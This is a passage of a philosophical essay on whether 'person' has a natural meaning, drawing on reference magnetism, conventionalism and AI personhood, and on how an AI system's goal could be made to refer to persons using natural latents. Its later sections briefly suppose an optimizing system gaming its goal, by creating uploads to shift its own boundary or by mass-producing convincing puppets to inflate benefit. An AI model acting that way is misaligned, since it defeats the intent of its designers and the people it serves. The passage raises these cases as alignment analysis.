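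To find out whether "person" is more like "gold" or "jade", we need a case in which the most natural candidate excludes someone whom nearly everyone counts as a person. Newborns are such a case in the toy model of bodies and minds. When we scored each candidate on its own members, the best one required both a living human body and a mind that can reason and know itself, which a newborn lacks. Suppose psychologists with far better data announced that newborns do fall outside the natural class nearest to our use of "person". Unlike the prospectors who learned some chemistry, hardly any parents would take back their claim that their newborn is a person. They would think the psychologists had found an interesting class and given it the wrong name.

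A defender could answer that parents defer to a different natural class, the human species, which includes newborns. But suppose a doctor discovers that a man's neighbour of twenty years belongs to another species, which evolved separately but looks and talks like ours. The man might stop calling her human, but it is hard to believe that he would stop calling her a person. So neither the mental class nor the biological one seems to determine what counts as a person in the way that chemistry determines what counts as gold.

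These are guesses about what people would say, though fairly safe ones. They count against the idea that speakers intend "person" to stand for whichever nearby class is most natural. They don't refute Chalmers's intermediate version of magnetism. On that version, naturalness settles only the cases that speakers' dispositions leave open, and people have firm dispositions about newborns and neighbours. But its defender would have to explain why naturalness should settle the unclear cases when speakers go against it in the clear ones.

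Newborns also cause trouble for measuring fit by counting true judgements, which worked for gold. About one living human being in 750 is less than a month old, so if a speaker made one judgement about each human being, a candidate meaning that excluded newborns would make only one judgement in 750 false. If fit and naturalness had equal weight, a lead of little more than a thousandth in naturalness would be enough for "person" to exclude newborns. To avoid this, a follower of Lewis has to count some judgements for much more than others, and the obvious ones to favour are those about whom it would be wrong to kill. The moral importance of the word would then help to fix its meaning before naturalness was considered.

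### Moral Twin Earth

Disagreement between communities gives magnetists another reason to extend their view to words like "person". Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes is a different chemical. Its inhabitants use "water" to mean that chemical, so a visitor from Earth who says the lakes contain no water doesn't contradict them.

In the early 1990s the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons told a similar story about "right". On Moral Twin Earth people use the word as we do, to decide how to act and whom to blame. But suppose the consequences of actions ultimately govern how we apply it, while rules of duty govern how they apply it. If a word meant whatever governed its use, people on the two planets would mean different things by "right" and, like the speakers in the story about water, could not contradict each other. Yet they do seem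 to disagree, for example about whether it is right to kill one man to save five.

Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson proposed in 2016 that reference magnetism solves this problem. If one moral property is far more natural than its rivals, "right" can refer to it on both planets, even though the way people use the word on each planet fits a slightly different property. People on the two planets then disagree about the same property, and at least one side is wrong.

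"Person" seems to behave the same way, at least in some cases. Suppose people on one planet call every living human being a person, while people on the other reserve the word for whatever can reason and know itself. Both planets forbid surgeons to take organs from a person who hasn't agreed to it. A surgeon from each planet examines a patient in a permanent coma who never agreed. They accept the same facts about her brain, but one says she is a person and the other says she isn't. Translating each other's words wouldn't settle this, because they would still disagree about whether to take her organs.

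Whether the surgeons seem to disagree depends heavily on what they use the word "person" for. If one planet used it only to work out how many graves it needed, and the other only to work out how many ballot papers, the surgeons would notice that they were counting different things and would not seem to disagree. So the example supports magnetism only if the shared use of the word can't explain the apparent disagreement by itself.

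Natural latents would matter most if magnetism about "person" were true, because we could then tell which surgeon was mistaken by finding the candidate closest to a natural latent. One obstacle is that there is no ranking between the bodily and mental candidates. Another is that natural latents depend on how common different beings are. In the earlier figures, the bodily candidate had the smaller error over all things when there were no uploads, and the mental candidate did when uploads were plentiful. If one surgeon came from a planet without uploads and the other from a planet full of them, "person" would refer to a different property on each planet, and the surgeons would be talking past each other after all. Lewis's naturalness avoids this problem because he thought it was the same in every world.

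Xie (2023), in *Brutal Personal Identity*, proposes a property of persons that would also be the same everywhere. He holds that Person is a fundamental natural kind, which no complete description of reality could leave out. Neither physical nor mental facts explain why something belongs to this kind, so two beings could be alike in every other respect and only one of them be a person. If he is right, "person" has as good a magnet as any word could have. But we couldn't find that kind through natural latents, because two such beings would give us the same observations. Xie treats bodily and mental continuity as fallible evidence that someone is the same person, much like matching fingerprints or clothing, and a latent inferred from bodies and behaviour would also be fallible evidence at best.

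### Meaning from practical role

If the surgeons disagree because they both use "person" to decide whose organs they may take, that use may give the word its meaning. The philosopher Matti Eklund examines this kind of view in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). He uses "normative role" for whatever distinguishes how we use words like "ought" from how we use other words. On one view, two words with the same normative role must stand for the same property. The surgeons would then mean the same thing by "person", even if they applied it to different beings.

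It isn't obvious that "person" is a normative predicate. *Review of “Choosing Normative Concepts”* explains that Eklund's book defends the view that a predicate is normative because of the normative use associated with its meaning. On this view, "person" is normative if assigning rights and concern is part of what it means, but not if that is only something people often do with the word. "It's a person, but nobody need care what happens to it" sounds close to a contradiction, while the same remark about a living organism does not. But a notice in a lift that allows eight persons is about weight. The word probably has a normative use and a plainer one.

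It is also unclear how a role could select a property. Williams gave an answer for moral wrongness in *Normative Reference Magnets* (2018). He starts from the principle that the correct interpretation of someone's thoughts makes her as reasonable as possible. Someone who judges an act wrong is disposed to blame whoever did it, so her concept stands for the property that makes such blame reasonable. If the same acts deserve blame on both planets, the concept has the same reference on both. Williams needs assumptions about morality for this, but he doesn't need wrongness to be natural in Lewis's sense.

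Nobody seems to have applied his argument to "person", but it extends easily. Someone who judges that a being is a person is disposed to consider its interests and to refuse to kill it for its organs. "Person" would then stand for whatever makes that treatment reasonable. Most people think it reasonable to treat newborns and the neighbour in this way, so the account gives the expected answer that both are persons.

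On this account, naturalness matters only if the word's role requires it. The role of "contagious" requires it because we use the word to decide whom to isolate, and isolating people makes sense only if those who can spread the disease really differ from those who can't. For "person", the reason to be careful with a being may be that it can suffer, and its suffering would be no worse if it shared many correlated features with other beings that suffer.

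Natural latents could still help people identify which beings are persons. Nobody observes another being's pain directly. If pain were a natural latent over cries, flinching and activity in certain nerves, a doctor could infer it from a patient's nerve activity when the patient couldn't cry. The latent would be evidence of what mattered, but the word's role would still determine what "person" meant. This evidence is weakest for a being that shows one of the signs for an unusual reason, such as a chatbot that has learned from human writing how to describe pain.

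The harder problem is that different parts of the role of "person" call for different properties. Blame is reasonable only for a being that can understand what it did, while concern is reasonable for anything that can be hurt. Gray and colleagues' respondents made a similar distinction, tying punishment to Agency and reluctance to harm to Experience. A newborn deserves a great deal of concern but no blame, so newborns would not be persons if the whole role counted. If only concern counted, dogs would be persons, unless persons are owed a special kind of concern, and then someone would have to explain what makes that kind reasonable.

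### When two communities have the same role and different properties

Eklund himself doubts that role fixes reference. In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026), he points out that well-known theories of how moral words refer also appeal to other things, such as causes or ordinary people's beliefs about morality. He adds that it seems mysterious how a word's power to guide action could select a property. If role doesn't fix reference, concepts with the same role can ascribe different properties. Eklund calls such concepts conflicting alternatives.

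McPherson illustrates the result with a character called Bad Guy in *Choosing Normative Concepts*, a review with the same title as Eklund's book. Bad Guy does terrible things, but he belongs to a community whose word "ought*" has the role of our "ought" and applies to exactly those things. When we say that he ought not to have done them, he replies that he did what he ought* to have done, and both claims are true. For every criticism we make in our words, he may have a matching criticism of us in his. The surgeons could be in the same position, each correctly applying a different concept with the role of "person".

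Naturalness might end this stand-off, if the surgeon whose concept marks a real division has the better concept. According to McPherson, Eklund objects that this threatens to change the subject, because a more fundamental property can matter less to how we should act. In a 2026 paper, Eklund states the difficulty for any claim that one set of concepts is privileged. If "privileged" is a normative word, the other community may have its own version of it that applies to its own concepts instead. If the word is purely descriptive, calling concepts privileged doesn't answer someone who is wondering which concepts should guide him.

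An error measured in bits is descriptive. The second surgeon could agree that the first surgeon's "person" was 0.03 bits closer to a natural latent and still ask why that should decide whose organs he may take. McPherson complains that Eklund spends only one paragraph on the reply that our words stand for normative properties. Even if that reply works for "ought", it doesn't help someone who relies on natural latents, because natural latents are defined only in terms of probabilities.

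Eklund thinks that a similar problem remains even if role does fix reference, because another community's concepts may not correspond one to one with ours. Instead of "person", a community might have one word for whatever can answer for its actions and another for whatever can be hurt. Its members could decide how to treat newborns, coma patients and chatbots without asking which of them were persons. We might ask whether their two words are better than our one, but "better" is also a word from one system or the other.

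Eklund worries about this on behalf of the "ardent realist", who believes that reality itself favours some ways of acting. His own view, he says, may be that the further question is an illusion, and that there are only the facts about what we ought to do and what they ought* to do. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, replies that ardent realists don't need the roles of normative words to fix what those words apply to, and that their doing so wouldn't secure ardent realism anyway. So a defender of the role view can explain why the surgeons seem to disagree, but needs further argument to show that reality favours one of them.

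### Convention and concern

Some philosophers say that communities with different beliefs about persons can each be right. Kristie Miller describes two such communities in *Deciphering Person-identity Conventionalism*. The somatophiles expect to die in a teletransporter, a machine that destroys the body and recreates the mind elsewhere, so they don't look forward to anything that happens afterwards. The other community, called the teletransporters, expects to survive the machine and plans accordingly. Both communities know all the physical facts, and on Miller's view both are right about themselves.

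Conventionalists say, roughly, that tomorrow's surgical patient will be the same person as a man today because the man fears the operation as his own, and because other people will hold the patient to the man's promises and let him keep the man's house. Most of us suppose the reverse, that the man fears the operation because the patient will be him. Miller calls these attitudes and habits person-directed practices. Somatophiles and teletransporters both use the notion of a person to organise blame, property and hopes for the future, but the relation that plays this role is bodily for somatophiles and mental for teletransporters. Miller counts this as an advantage of her view, while Eklund would see it as a potential source of conflicting alternatives.

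Conventionalists disagree about how practices do their work:

- Practices of speech may decide which of several existing candidates "person" refers to. Sider's view belongs here, with the addition that our speech leaves the choice open.
- Person-directed practices may decide it, so that the persons are whichever candidates our concern is organised around.
- Practices may be part of what persons are made of, much as a nation consists of some land together with the habits that make it a nation.
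- There may strictly be no such objects as persons. "Person" would work like "puppy", and apply to an animal during a phase in which it is conscious, reasons about its future and has certain rights.

Miller and David Braddon-Mitchell have defended the nation-like version, on which a conscious human animal would not be a person if it never planned or regretted anything and nobody treated it as having rights.

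Braddon-Mitchell and Miller, in *Conativism about Personal Identity*, later defended a version on which each person's desires settle which relation makes them the same person over time. On their view, if Martha cares only about futures in which her body continues, she would die in the teletransporter, while someone with different desires would survive it. They agree with Sider that use and eligibility don't select a single relation for everyone, but they deny that this leaves the matter indeterminate, because each person's own attitudes select one.

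One objection is that people can be mistaken about their own survival. Miller imagines a community whose members expect to live on, after being beheaded, as particular eagle-like birds. A visitor who is also due to be beheaded learns of a herb that would make him feel the same way. It seems absurd that eating it could save him. Miller's preferred answers limit what concern can achieve. She suggests either that people can truly anticipate a later being's experiences only if they expect it to remember theirs, or that survival requires mental continuity as well as the practices. On either answer, the community is wrong about the birds.

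The objection is more serious when the question is who counts as a person. If a community's treatment of people settled this, a society that denied slaves all rights would have been correct that they weren't persons. Miller's practices include self-concern, so a conventionalist can reply that slaves made plans, felt regret and held one another responsible, whatever their owners thought. Someone who thinks that only the wider community's recognition counts can't give that reply.

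Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) come close to that position in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, which is about AI agents that run for long periods and remember past dealings. They write that "like all concepts, personhood has never been discovered". They regard it as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers because doing so is useful. They think a community can confer some of these without the others, as a landowner may let someone farm a field without letting him sell it.

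Leibo and colleagues give two examples from law. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused, because the owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. In 2017, after more than a century of struggle, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person. The law describes the river as a living whole and an ancestor of the local Māori people, and doesn't claim it is conscious. Leibo and colleagues suggest treating an AI agent that has outlived its owner and pays its own server costs like the ship, so that a court could seize its money. They say a family might come to see an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages as more like the river.

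Leibo and colleagues expect their approach to weaken the distinction between legal persons, such as companies, and natural persons like us. But ordinary speakers hold firmly to that distinction. They don't think that scrapping a ship is killing someone, even if a court once arrested the ship. Leibo and colleagues can correctly say that the ship has a different bundle, but that doesn't explain why people feel free to change the ship's bundle and not a newborn's.

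### Natural latents without natural meanings

If convention or concern decides what a person is, natural latents might still explain why people's conventions resemble one another. People can organise their lives only around relations they can track. A somatophile recognises his friends by their faces and a teletransporter by their memories, which persist between meetings. A convention that counted people as the same person only if they met on a Tuesday would be hard to follow without careful records. So we should expect practices to settle on relations that are close to natural latents over the stages of a life. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller set a different limit by requiring that fully rational and informed people be able to care about the relation.

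Leibo and colleagues say that anything with a bundle of obligations needs to be "addressable", meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and impose consequences on it. Human beings are addressable through their bodies and names. An agent whose memory and character formed a natural latent over people's dealings with it would be easy to identify. But a community can also register an agent with an authority, as it does companies, or give it a cryptographic address, so a natural latent would be convenient but not necessary.

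As pragmatists, Leibo and colleagues judge concepts by their usefulness in particular contexts. They also reject arguments that infer an objective reality from the convergence of scientific discussion, and that kind of reasoning makes the convergence of different minds philosophically interesting. Someone could accept every theorem about natural latents and still agree with them about "person", because the theorems concern what predictors can share, not which rights to confer on anybody.

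### What speakers could tell us

The three accounts lead to different predictions about what people would say in unusual cases. The predictions below assume that speakers understand the word "person", that role determines what the word refers to where the role view applies, and that "convention" means the practices of a whole community.

| Case | If naturalness fixes the meaning | If practical role fixes it | If convention fixes it |
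|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists find that newborns fall outside the nearest natural class | People withdraw the word | People keep it, since newborns still need the same care | People keep it, since they still treat newborns as persons |
| A state removes all rights from a minority, and most citizens approve | The minority are still persons | They are still persons | They are no longer persons there |
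| Two communities agree on the facts about a coma patient and call her different things | At least one is wrong | At least one is wrong | Each is right about its own members |
| Scientists put uploads in the same natural class as their originals | Undecided people start to call them persons | They do so only if the finding affects how to treat uploads | They do so once others deal with uploads as persons |

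The mind-perception surveys don't test these predictions, but history gives some evidence about the case of the minority. British campaigners against slavery in the 1780s used the motto "Am I not a man and a brother?" to ask readers to admit something already true. If they had thought the word's meaning was a matter of convention, they would more naturally have asked to change it. Leibo and colleagues could reply that people make emphatic political claims this way, which is also their interpretation of arguments that an AI is a person. The motto shows how the campaigners saw the matter, but a pragmatist may think they were wrong about their own language.

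A survey could separate naturalness from role better than history can, because campaigners against slavery could appeal to shared humanity both as a natural class and as a reason for decent treatment. Following the last row of the table, researchers could tell some people only that uploads belong to the same natural class as their originals, and tell others only that uploads suffer when deleted. If the first report changed people's use of "person" as much as the second did, that would be good evidence that they defer to natural divisions when they use the word. The researchers would need to run the same test on "gold" and "jade" to check that it can detect whether people defer.

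Answers might also depend on whose future is at stake. Many people would probably accept that a somatophile and a teletransporter could each be right about their own survival, but not that two surgeons who disagree about the same patient could both be right. That would suggest that concern fixes what "the same person" means when people think about themselves, while the role of protecting others fixes what "a person" means.

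## What an AI system would pursue if "person" stayed indeterminate

Two surgeons who disagree about whether a coma patient is a person can ask a court to decide, but an AI system instructed to protect the interests of all persons might have to act before it could ask anyone. Its actions would then depend on what its goal referred to. Even if philosophers agreed on what "person" refers to, designers would still have to make the system's goal refer to the same thing.

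### Making a goal refer to something in the world

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* imagines an AI that tries to learn what a man wants by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but the pictures hardly show it, so he ranks that world as highly as the others. He ranks a world low when its pictures include a news photograph of mass graves. The AI may conclude that he wants genocides kept out of the news.

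An AI should pursue what a man values, not his impression of it. But he might want ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, even though ghosts don't exist. Wentworth thinks this problem arises because what we value depends on latent variables in our own models of the world. People cared about trees and friends long before anyone knew about quantum fields, so their values can't take a complete physical description as input. Yet people care about how their friends really are, including things about their friends that they will never learn.

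The problem is therefore to say which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latents in a human's model. If the AI adopts the human's model, it inherits that model's mistakes. If it uses a better model, that model may contain nothing that matches what the human cares about.

Natural latents could provide the match. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes Alice, who explains a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, and a neural network that predicts the same numbers in some complicated way. If a researcher finds activity inside the network that is a natural latent over two batches of the numbers, that activity must carry approximately the same information as the die's bias.

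If designers found a match like this for "tree", they could connect the system's goal to that part of its model. The goal would be about trees rather than what Wentworth calls "quoted human concepts". An atheist, for example, has a quoted concept of a ghost because she can predict what believers will say about ghosts, but her own model of the world doesn't include any.

Wentworth claims only that this would work "in at least some cases". He expects everyday concepts to need more complicated structures, built from several natural latents, which he and Lorell are still working out. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, from June 2026, criticizes their examples for being mostly things like gases and dogs, and very rarely fuzzy concepts such as friendship or goodness. It proposes consciousness as a test case but doesn't yet work through it. "Person" also poses a different problem from "ghost", because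 it has several possible referents rather than none.

### Whose boundary the system follows

Suppose a system treats an uploaded mind as a person, and its designers want to know whether it has made a mistake. The intended meaning of "person" may have no settled boundary that clearly includes or excludes the upload, in which case their question has no answer. The distinction between what the man in Wentworth's example values and what he thinks he is getting doesn't help here, because it requires a fact he could be wrong about.

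The intended meaning may instead have a boundary that nobody knows, as epistemicists believe. Or the boundary may be clear enough, but some fact about the upload may be unclear, such as whether it has experiences. In either case, the system could sensibly assign a probability that the upload is a person, look for evidence, and put off anything irreversible.

The system's internal concept of a person may also have its own boundary, whatever its designers intended. Charlie Steiner suggests one way this could happen in *Another problem for natural abstractions is laziness*. Once a neural network has learned one way to solve a problem, training does little to make it learn a second, because a second would not improve its score. A network that learned to recognise people by their bodies might therefore never learn to recognise them by their thinking. It would then leave out uploads even if its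 designers had meant to include them.

The designers see only how the system treats the upload, so they may be unable to tell these explanations apart. More evidence about uploads would help only if there were an unknown fact. If the system had drawn its own boundary, the designers would need to examine the system, and they might find a sharp boundary there even though the word "person" had none.

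### Why a classifier always has an answer

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort things into categories. Suppose two simple classifiers learn "person" from examples of adults and chairs. Each adds points for having a living human body and for being able to hold a conversation, then subtracts 3. A standard formula, the logistic function, turns the total into a percentage. Program A gives 4 points for a body and 2 for conversation, and Program B reverses those points.

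| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95% | 95% |
| Chair | 5% | 5% |
| Patient in a permanent coma | 73% | 27% |
| Uploaded mind | 27% | 73% |

The two programs do equally well on the training examples, so the examples give no reason to prefer either. But both return an answer about patients and uploads, because the formula works for any combination of features. If there is no fact about whether the patient is a person, Program A's 73 per cent reflects only the points it happened to give for bodies and conversation, not the probability that she is a person.

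Designers could add disputed cases to the training examples and let people label them. If 60 per cent of the labellers called coma patients persons, a well-trained program would return about 60 per cent, accurately predicting what labellers say. Designers could also let the program answer "borderline", but it would then need one cutoff between clear persons and borderline cases and another between borderline cases and everything else.

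A concept doesn't have to include a cutoff. Wentworth and Lorell say that the precise definition of "dogs" is the set of statistics that describe the dog cluster, not a surface with all the dogs on one side of it. A system could represent persons the same way. But once it has to divide something among persons, it has to give each borderline being some amount, even if that amount is zero.

### Three policies for ninety persons and ten others

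Suppose a system's goal is to maximise the total benefit to persons, and its choices affect 90 clear persons and 10 borderline beings. Only the 90 count on a narrow reading of "person", while all 100 count on a broad one. The system can choose among three policies.

| | Units to each clear person | Units to each borderline being | Total on the narrow reading | Total on the broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
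| Policy 1 | 10 | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Policy 2 | 9.5 | 10 | 855 | 955 |
| Policy 3 | 8 | 0 | 720 | 720 |

Policy 3 is worse than both others on either reading, so the system can reject it without deciding what "person" means. Lewis reasoned the same way about the shedding cat. The method doesn't rank Policies 1 and 2, because Policy 1 is 45 units better on the narrow reading and Policy 2 is 55 units better on the broad one.

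A real system would still choose one policy or the other. If the ten were coma patients and the system weighted what they received by Program A's 73 per cent, Policy 2 would be worth about 928 units and the system would choose it. With Program B's 27 per cent, Policy 2 would be worth only 882, and the system would choose Policy 1. The decision would depend on how many points a program gave for bodies, a number nobody had chosen for this purpose.

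Policy 2 is the better choice whenever the weight on the borderline beings is above 45 per cent. If there is an unknown fact about whether they are persons, the weight is the probability that they are, and the system can use the evidence to estimate whether that probability is above 45 per cent. If there is no such fact, the weight expresses how much their interests should count, which is a moral decision rather than an estimate.

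Counting the readings that favor each policy would not avoid the decision, because the result depends on how we group the ten beings. If they are five uploads and five embryos, there are four readings, since each group may or may not count. Policy 2 does better on three of them, because including either group alone raises its total to 905. If we treat the ten as one group, there are only two readings, and Policy 2 does better on one.

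The system also shouldn't switch freely between readings. Suppose it starts with Policy 1, adopts the broad reading and switches to Policy 2. It then returns to the narrow reading and is offered a fourth policy, which gives each clear person 9.8 units and the others nothing. The system switches again, because on the narrow reading this policy is worth 882 units and Policy 2 is worth 855. It ends up with 882 units on either reading when it could have kept 900. To avoid this, it has to keep to one reading or refuse any option that is worse on every reading than one it gave up.

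### What a designer could do with part of a boundary

With a natural latent near "person", designers would at least know which cases are clear. But a reader of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* worried that several concepts that work very differently might fit the same latent, so finding it would not identify the concept the designers meant. Another reader replied that the post's example showed something else, which is fair. The worry still applies to "person", because in the toy model of bodies and minds, "has a body" and "has both a body and a mind" are ways of grouping the values of one latent.

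Steiner makes a similar point about "human values" in *One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them*. People use that phrase for several different concepts, and if any of them is natural, most of the others probably are too. They may even form a continuum. The more similar concepts there are, the more carefully designers have to choose the examples meant to pick one out.

*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* tentatively replies that some abstractions are more natural than others, and suggests that the most natural one is a minimal latent that captures what the acceptable versions of human values have in common. When a reader asked what such a minimal model could be used for, the reply was that it would be existentially safe for an AI to optimise.

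The candidates for "person" have only the 90 clear persons in common. This shared part of the meaning is useful for ruling out policies but is a poor goal to maximise. A designer could safely use it to reject Policy 3. But a system that tried to maximise benefits to those 90 and nobody else would choose Policy 1 and give the other ten nothing, which amounts to adopting the narrow reading.

Where the candidates differ, the system could ask people. It would have to ask directly, because it could learn little from their past choices. Wentworth points out that people's behaviour doesn't reveal how much they value the happiness of those their choices never affect, and nobody has yet had to choose how to treat an upload. The system would also have to describe what each policy would do to the ten beings, or people might overlook them, as the man overlooked the genocide. Someone would have to decide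 whose answers counted, and leaving out the ten would treat them as outsiders before the vote had settled whether they were.

Designers could also stipulate a boundary, and they would have to if people couldn't agree and the system had to act. Everyone would then know what the system would do, and they could argue about the boundary and revise it. Early embryos would probably need a stipulation, because they are too rare to affect a latent's errors much. Uploads would probably need one too, because no system has observed any.

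A stipulated boundary for "person" should not simply follow whatever clusters exist at the time, because a powerful system could change them. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of minivans and pickup trucks, which would stop forming two clusters if manufacturers built enough vehicles of other shapes. Similarly, if a system found uploads easy to satisfy and its boundary depended on how common they were, it could create enough of them to bring them inside the boundary. Designers can prevent this by fixing the boundary in advance, but they would then have to update it themselves as new kinds of being appeared.

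### Things that only seem to be persons

Even if a latent fits the clear cases well, a similar concept could be mistaken for it. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's introduction to natural latents points out that if "good" is a natural abstraction, "seems superficially good but is actually bad" is one too. Someone who wants to find "good" inside a trained model has to separate it from that concept and from every mixture of the two. The reader expects this to be easy for some concepts, such as "diamond", and much harder for others, such as "human values".

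The corresponding concept for "person" is "seems to be a person but isn't". A shop mannequin fits it, and so does a recorded voice that pauses for replies. Suppose people label 1,000 written conversations, half with humans and half with simple scripted programs, and the scripts fool them 30 per cent of the time. A classifier that had learned which partners were persons would disagree with 150 of the labels. Training on those labels would favour the wrong concept, because a classifier that had learned which partners seemed to be persons could match all of them.

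A system that protected whatever seemed to be a person might neglect a patient who was fully conscious but could not move or speak. If its goal were to maximise benefits to persons, it could raise its total by making thousands of convincing puppets and giving each ten units of benefit.

Natural latents help distinguish a person from a perfect imitation only if the observables include more than outward signs. If the observables are only a thing's words, tone of voice and facial expressions, any latent that one of them reveals will have the same value for both. Looking inside a mannequin or reading a script's code would expose the imitation, but people can look inside a large language model and still disagree about whether it is a person.

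Designers could teach a classifier to tell persons from imitations by labelling the imitations correctly, but only when they agree on which things are imitations. Someone who thinks persons must have living bodies will label an upload an imitation, while someone who thinks persons are minds will label it a person.
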